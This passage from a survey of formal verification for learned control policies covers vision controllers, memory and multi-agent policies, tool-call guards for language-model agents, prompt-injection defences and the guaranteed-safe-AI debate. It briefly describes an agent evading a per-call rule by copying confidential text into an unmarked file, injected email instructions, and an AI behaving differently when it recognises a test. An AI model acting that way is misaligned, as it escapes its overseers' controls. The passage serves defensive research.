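These guarantees assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the samples. Runs with the reflective surfaces covered would be weak evidence about the unmodified hallway. Samari and colleagues also point out that rare but critical violations remain possible. Lipschitz conditions can exclude them, but the number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the number of variables. Both approaches need many separate starts, so they mainly suit simulators.

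If we know the form of the equations, a single run can provide enough data. Suppose we know that the toy system is linear and has no disturbance. If x goes from 1 to 1.1 with u = 0, and then to 0.61 with u = −0.6, the two steps determine both coefficients. With a disturbance of up to 0.05, the first step shows that the growth factor is within 0.05 of 1.1. That is precise enough, since the policy is safe for any growth factor up to 1.55. But if the real system has a delayed motor, the assumed equation is wrong, and the conclusion that the policy is safe may also be wrong.

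### Monitoring the premises at run time

A monitor can catch modeling errors that nobody anticipated by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. In the toy system, it can subtract 0.5x from the next state to obtain the disturbance. If the result exceeds 0.05 in size, either the model or the bound is wrong, and the monitor can switch to a fallback controller.

The monitor can respond only after the first violation, so the system needs enough margin to stay safe through it. From x = 1, a disturbance of 0.3 moves the state to 0.8, which leaves time to react, but a disturbance of 0.55 takes it out of the safe set immediately. The fallback also has to work under the conditions that caused the alarm, so its proof cannot rely on the same faulty model.

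For the racing car, the monitor would have to detect LiDAR faults. The car moves at most 24 centimetres between readings, so a beam that jumps from 1 to 5 metres may be faulty, but it may also have swept past the corner of a turn, and the missing beams caused crashes in the turns. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor would need to know the car's position from another source.

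## Decisions with partial information, other agents or vague goals

The racing car's policy received 21 distances, and the verifier could calculate each one from the car's position. Most of the proofs so far rely on a setting like this, with a few state variables, equations for the motion and an unsafe region defined by inequalities. Many policies work without some of these. A camera image doesn't give the state variables directly, a policy with a memory acts on more than it currently sees, and nobody has equations for other drivers or for the contents of a web page.

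### Camera images

Suppose a car must brake for an obstacle, and its policy receives a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. The unsafe states are easy to describe, because a crash means the distance to the obstacle is zero, but the matching images are much harder to describe. A box that lets each of the 1,024 pixels vary slightly around one photograph covers sensor noise, but not a new shadow or an obstacle one metre closer, which can change some pixels completely. A box wide enough to contain all these photographs would consist almost entirely of images that no camera could take. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes the practical alternative of approximating the camera and returning the analysis to the state space.

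*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) does this with an image-generating network, like the one in front of the taxiing controller described earlier. The network computes an image g(s, z) from the state s and a few extra numbers z, which represent everything else that affects the image. Suppose the camera in the toy system reads x + z, with |z| ≤ 0.1. The policy then outputs −0.6(x + z), and z acts like another disturbance in the next state, 0.5x − 0.6z + w, which lies within ±0.61.

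The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it matters what z stands for. In the 2021 design, z is random noise without a physical meaning, so we can't tell which lighting conditions a proof for a range of z covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes z and generates one image per state. This makes the analysis easier, but the proof then doesn't cover changes in lighting. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead makes each extra number a physical quantity with a stated range. Its proofs let these quantities change at every step, so they cover both steady and flickering conditions.

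Akinwande and colleagues tested their method on emergency braking, dividing distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the program first simulates many random starting states and images. If any simulation ends in a crash, the program marks the cell as unsafe. Otherwise it computes sets that enclose the reachable states forwards in time, splits these sets where necessary, and finally works backwards from the crash states.

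| Images | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Unsettled | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, older generator | Earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, older generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The second row gives a complete answer for a policy that acts on images. Backward analysis proved 3,774 of the cells safe, more than all the other techniques combined. Most of the crashes are unavoidable under any policy, because the model car brakes at no more than 7.93 m/s² and needs 57 metres to stop from top speed. These unavoidable crashes account for about 32 per cent of the states.

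However, the program completed its analysis only for the less realistic image generator. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means that two images are identical, that generator's images scored 0.449 against frames from the driving simulator. The new colour generator scored 0.823, but the program had not yet analysed 1,822 of its cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They also replaced the part of the original colour policy that estimates distance, which uses attention (discussed below). In ten GPU-hours, the program verified 10 cells with the original part and 120 with the replacement, but the replacement's distance estimates were less than half as accurate.

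All of this work was for a system with only two state variables. Both generators were trained on simulated images, and no formal result relates either generator's output to images from a real camera, so the model error discussed in the previous section remains.

### Policies with memory

A single observation often leaves out something important. For example, a photograph of a car doesn't show its speed. A recurrent neural network handles this by keeping a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation. The network's action depends on both the hidden state and the observation, so a verifier has to determine which hidden states can occur with which observations.

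Suppose the toy system's policy stores the previous state p and acts on the average of p and the current state x, so that u = −0.3x − 0.3p. The next state is 0.8x − 0.3p + w. If p equals x at the start, the state stays within ±0.55 from the first step on. But a verifier that lets x and p each range from −1 to 1 must include the case x = 1 and p = −1, which leads to 1.15. This is a false alarm, because the system can't move from −1 to 1 in one step.

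Here we can rule out the impossible pair by hand. In a trained network, nobody knows what the hidden numbers mean, and the feasible combinations can have a complicated shape. One approach is to unroll the network over a fixed number of steps, but the computation can grow exponentially with that number. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that measuring the share of hidden states that lead to a forbidden action is #P-hard, and estimate it by sampling instead:

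1. During training, their program RNN-ProVe records the hidden states that occur in each state of the environment.
2. It trains a classifier to recognise feasible hidden states from these records.
3. For a state of interest, it draws random hidden states and discards those that the classifier rejects.
4. It counts how many of the remaining hidden states make the policy choose a forbidden action.

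The table shows results for a robot that must avoid obstacles on a grid. The baseline uses the same classifier and bounds the network's behaviour exhaustively.

| Grid | Hidden numbers | Violations, all hidden states | Violations, feasible ones | Stated margin | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% | ±1.0 points | 1.4% after 216 s |
| 8×8 | 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% | ±1.05 points | 13.0% after 1,051 s |
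| 16×16 | 12 | 4.9% | 0.8% | ±2.6 points | No result in 45 min |

On the smallest grid, ignoring feasibility made the policy look 17 times worse than it was. Once its classifier was trained, RNN-ProVe took less than a tenth of a second in every case. But its percentages are shares of the feasible hidden states, and a robot may visit some of these often and others almost never, so a share of 13 per cent doesn't mean that 13 per cent of runs end in a collision.

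The stated margins, which apply with 99 per cent confidence, also depend heavily on the classifier. It accepted about 13 per cent of the random candidates on the 4×4 grid. If it wrongly accepted 1 per cent of all candidates, those errors would make up about 8 per cent of the accepted candidates, far more than the stated margin allows. The classifier was 99.97 per cent accurate on held-out records, but the random candidates may not resemble those records. The method can't establish very low failure rates, because the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. A margin of one in a million would require over two trillion samples.

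### Several agents

Two policies that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose two charging stations share a cable that can carry 100 kilowatts, and each station's policy lets it draw up to 60. Either station can run alone without overloading the cable, but together they can draw 120. Checking each policy separately against the cable's limit would not reveal the possible overload.

Marzari and Marchesini count a team as violating its requirement when at least one agent violates its own, so they can check the agents separately. In one test, two agents have to push a box together, and each must choose to push when it stands in front of the box. On a 20×20 grid, the agent that failed more often did so in 1.7 per cent of its feasible hidden states. This definition works if the team's requirement is met whenever every agent meets its own, but it would miss the overloaded cable. Reporting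 only the worst agent can also understate the risk to a large team. If ten agents each fail independently in 2 per cent of cases, at least one fails in 18 per cent.

Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question under what conditions checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee that a team is safe. It is enough for the charging stations if each may draw at most 50 kilowatts, whatever the other does. Stations that stay within these limits also meet the joint limit, so we can verify each policy without analysing the other. However, a station then can't use the spare capacity when the other is idle. To use it safely, the stations must communicate, and the proof must cover delayed and lost messages.

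Checking the team as one system avoids this loss, but the system soon becomes too large to check. With five actions per agent, ten agents have almost ten million joint actions. If some agents belong to somebody else, the verifier also needs an assumption about what they might do, such as the limit on the rival drone's acceleration in the race described earlier.

### Networks, power grids and traffic

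Engineers know how a sensible computer network policy should react to certain measurements, even though networks have no obstacles or collisions. For example, a congestion controller limits how many packets a sender may have in transit (the congestion window). It should not enlarge this window when packets are already queueing for a long time.

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) builds such rules into the training of Orca, a learned congestion controller. Orca multiplies the window suggested by a conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, by 2^(2a), where a is the network's output and lies between −1 and 1. The network can therefore shrink the suggested window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold. If the current window and Cubic's suggestion are both 100 packets, the rule requires a ≤ 0. If interval bounds show only that a lies between −0.4 and 0.1 when queues are long, the window could grow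 to 115 packets, so the rule is unproved. C3 adds to the reward a measure of how far the computed range lies from the permitted one, which makes this a form of verified training.

In experiments, a controller trained in this way had up to 78 per cent lower 95th-percentile queueing delay than Orca, with comparable use of the available capacity. The proofs cover only single decisions, not this measured performance, and they hold on large parts of the input space but not all of it.

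*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) checks rules that compare two decisions. One policy it tests, Pensieve, chooses among six bitrates for streaming video from 25 inputs, which include the network speeds and download times of the last eight video segments. Under one rule, Pensieve should not choose a lower bitrate if the measured speed rises and nothing else changes. The verifier analyses two copies of the neural network, one for each set of inputs. It separately checks each of the 15 forbidden pairs of choices, such as 1,850 kilobits per second before the increase and 750 after it. If none is possible, the rule holds for every input in the stated range.

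This works because the networks are small and have few actions. A policy with 30 ordered actions would have 435 forbidden pairs, and at the study's limit of ten minutes per pair, checking them one after another could take three days. The proof doesn't require a model of the internet, since it covers every combination of past measurements, including impossible ones. But it doesn't show that the video will play without interruption. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a policy that always makes the same choice also satisfies such rules.

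Power grids need stronger guarantees because their parts affect one another. Jin and Lavaei's certificate for frequency control, described earlier, bounds how much the grid amplifies a disturbance, but it doesn't show that every line stays below its maximum load. Operators can also switch lines on and off. Twenty switchable lines allow about a million configurations, each with its own equations, so a policy that controls the switches is much harder to verify than one that adjusts a generator.

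The most important rule for traffic signals is that crossing directions must never have a green light together. Signal cabinets commonly contain a separate monitor that switches all lights to flashing if this happens, so the rule doesn't require a proof about the learned policy. The policy then affects only the timing. Any proof that its timing prevents long queues would need bounds on how many drivers arrive and what they do.

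### Language models as policies

A language model can also be a policy. Its observation is text containing the task and what has happened so far, and its action is more text, such as a command or a tool call (a request to another program). No existing method can prove a useful safety property of such a policy in an open environment.

One obstacle is attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. It computes a weighted average, with weights from a function called softmax that turns scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. Suppose two words have scores between −1 and 1 and carry values between 0.9 and 1. Every weighted average must then lie between 0.9 and 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately gets a range of 0.12 to 0.88 for each, and therefore a range of 0.21 to 1.76 for the result. Linear bounds can preserve more of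 the relationship between the weights, but the weights and the values both depend on the input, and the verifier has to bound their product in every layer. Even the small image transformers in the 2026 competition were hard for the leading verifier, and large language models have billions of parameters.

Marzari and colleagues add that these models reason over histories of varying length. Verifiers analyse a network with a fixed number of inputs, so a proof for texts of 100 words doesn't cover texts of 101. Checking texts one by one is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Verifying all small changes to a given text doesn't help much either, because adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning.

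A closed-loop proof also needs a rule for what can happen next in the environment, and nobody can write one for a web search or for a colleague who receives an email. Assuming that anything may happen would be sound, but it would make almost every bad outcome reachable, so the verifier could only return "unknown".

### Why "do no harm" is not yet checkable

Even a perfect verifier would need a precise property to check. Manganaris and colleagues explain that a formal specification starts from basic statements that are each true or false in every state. In their example, an office robot must never be in the conference room while the room is occupied, which means the statements "the robot is in the conference room" and "the conference room is occupied" must never be true together.

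"Do no harm" has no precise definition to verify. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on whether a copy exists, who needs it and what would have happened otherwise, and people may disagree about the answer. A designer could train a network to recognise harm and then try to prove that the policy never does anything the network classifies as harmful. This property is precise, but the proof would be wrong about harm wherever the network is. It is easier to replace the goal with narrower rules, such as "never delete anything outside the project folder". A program can check this rule from the tool call and the list of folders, but the rule still permits many harmful actions.

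### Checking tool calls against rules

Recent work on language-model agents mostly uses the same idea as a shield, with a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, introduces a small language for writing the guard's rules. Each rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. The guard can enforce a rule reliably, but somebody has to write the right rule. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for household robots, the rules missed 29 per cent of the risky actions, though 96 per cent of the actions they flagged were risky.

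*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a precise specification and to write a program that checks every action the agent proposes at run time. A conventional verifier proves that the program meets the specification. The proof covers only this short program, so the size of the language model doesn't matter. But if the model's specification misstates the user's request, the verifier will prove the wrong property.

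A rule that checks each tool call separately can also miss violations spread over several calls. For example, an agent barred from emailing files marked "confidential" could copy the text into an unmarked file and email that. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by tracking where data comes from. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task. Another processes untrusted material, such as incoming emails, but can't call tools. The system labels each piece of data with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels before every tool call, so copying the text doesn't remove the restriction.

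This design guarantees that an instruction hidden in an email can't change which steps the program takes. On AgentDojo, a set of office-like tasks, the system completed 77 per cent with this guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The guarantee doesn't cover a harmful request from the user, or a false statement in an email that the agent passes on as fact.

### Proofs about the software around a policy

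Language models have also made it much easier to prove things about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years, but this work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for every input under 64 megabytes. They assume a single-threaded program and a particular model of the processor and of Linux.

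The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, a small, separate program, checked each of these proofs, so we don't have to trust Claude to believe them. But they cover the code that Claude analysed, not Claude itself. An agent could open a private document with a library that never crashes and then send it to the wrong person. Verified software helps an agent's guard more directly, since a guard that crashes may stop protecting anything, but someone still has to choose the right rules for the guard.

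Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about software for building agents. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one such package, the Claude Agent SDK, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but argue that it doesn't yet show that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the model and specification well.

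### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose basing the safety of advanced AI on proofs of this kind. In their framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The certificate may be probabilistic, for example an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome. The docking study has the same structure on a small scale, with equations of motion as the world model, a speed limit as the safety specification, and a certificate.

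The proposal is meant to address the limits of testing. A capable AI will meet situations that its testers didn't think of, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. A certificate would cover every situation in the world model. A simple program can check the certificate even if an untrusted AI produced both the policy and the proof. AI can also help to build the world model.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is always about a model, and that the dangers people worry about most involve systems nobody can model in enough detail. For instance, to prove that a DNA synthesiser never produces anything harmful, we would need to predict what any DNA sequence could do in a human body.

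Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, answered such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A central argument is that the guarantee was always meant to be relative to a world model, and that this model can be cautious instead of complete. The synthesiser could reject every sequence not on an approved list. Proving that the machine follows the list would not require a model of the human body, but experts would still have to decide what belongs on it, and researchers could not use the machine for anything new.

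The 2026 software proofs weaken the objection that formal verification takes too much expert work. They don't address Dickson's objection about models, because a processor's behaviour is far easier to specify than that of people or cells. The emergency-braking study took over 1,000 GPU-hours for a world with only two state variables and a generator that produces poor images. The proposal is therefore most practical for narrow tasks with an agreed limit and well-understood physics, such as the shared charging cable. Nobody has yet written an adequate world model or specification for a general assistant that reads email and spends money.
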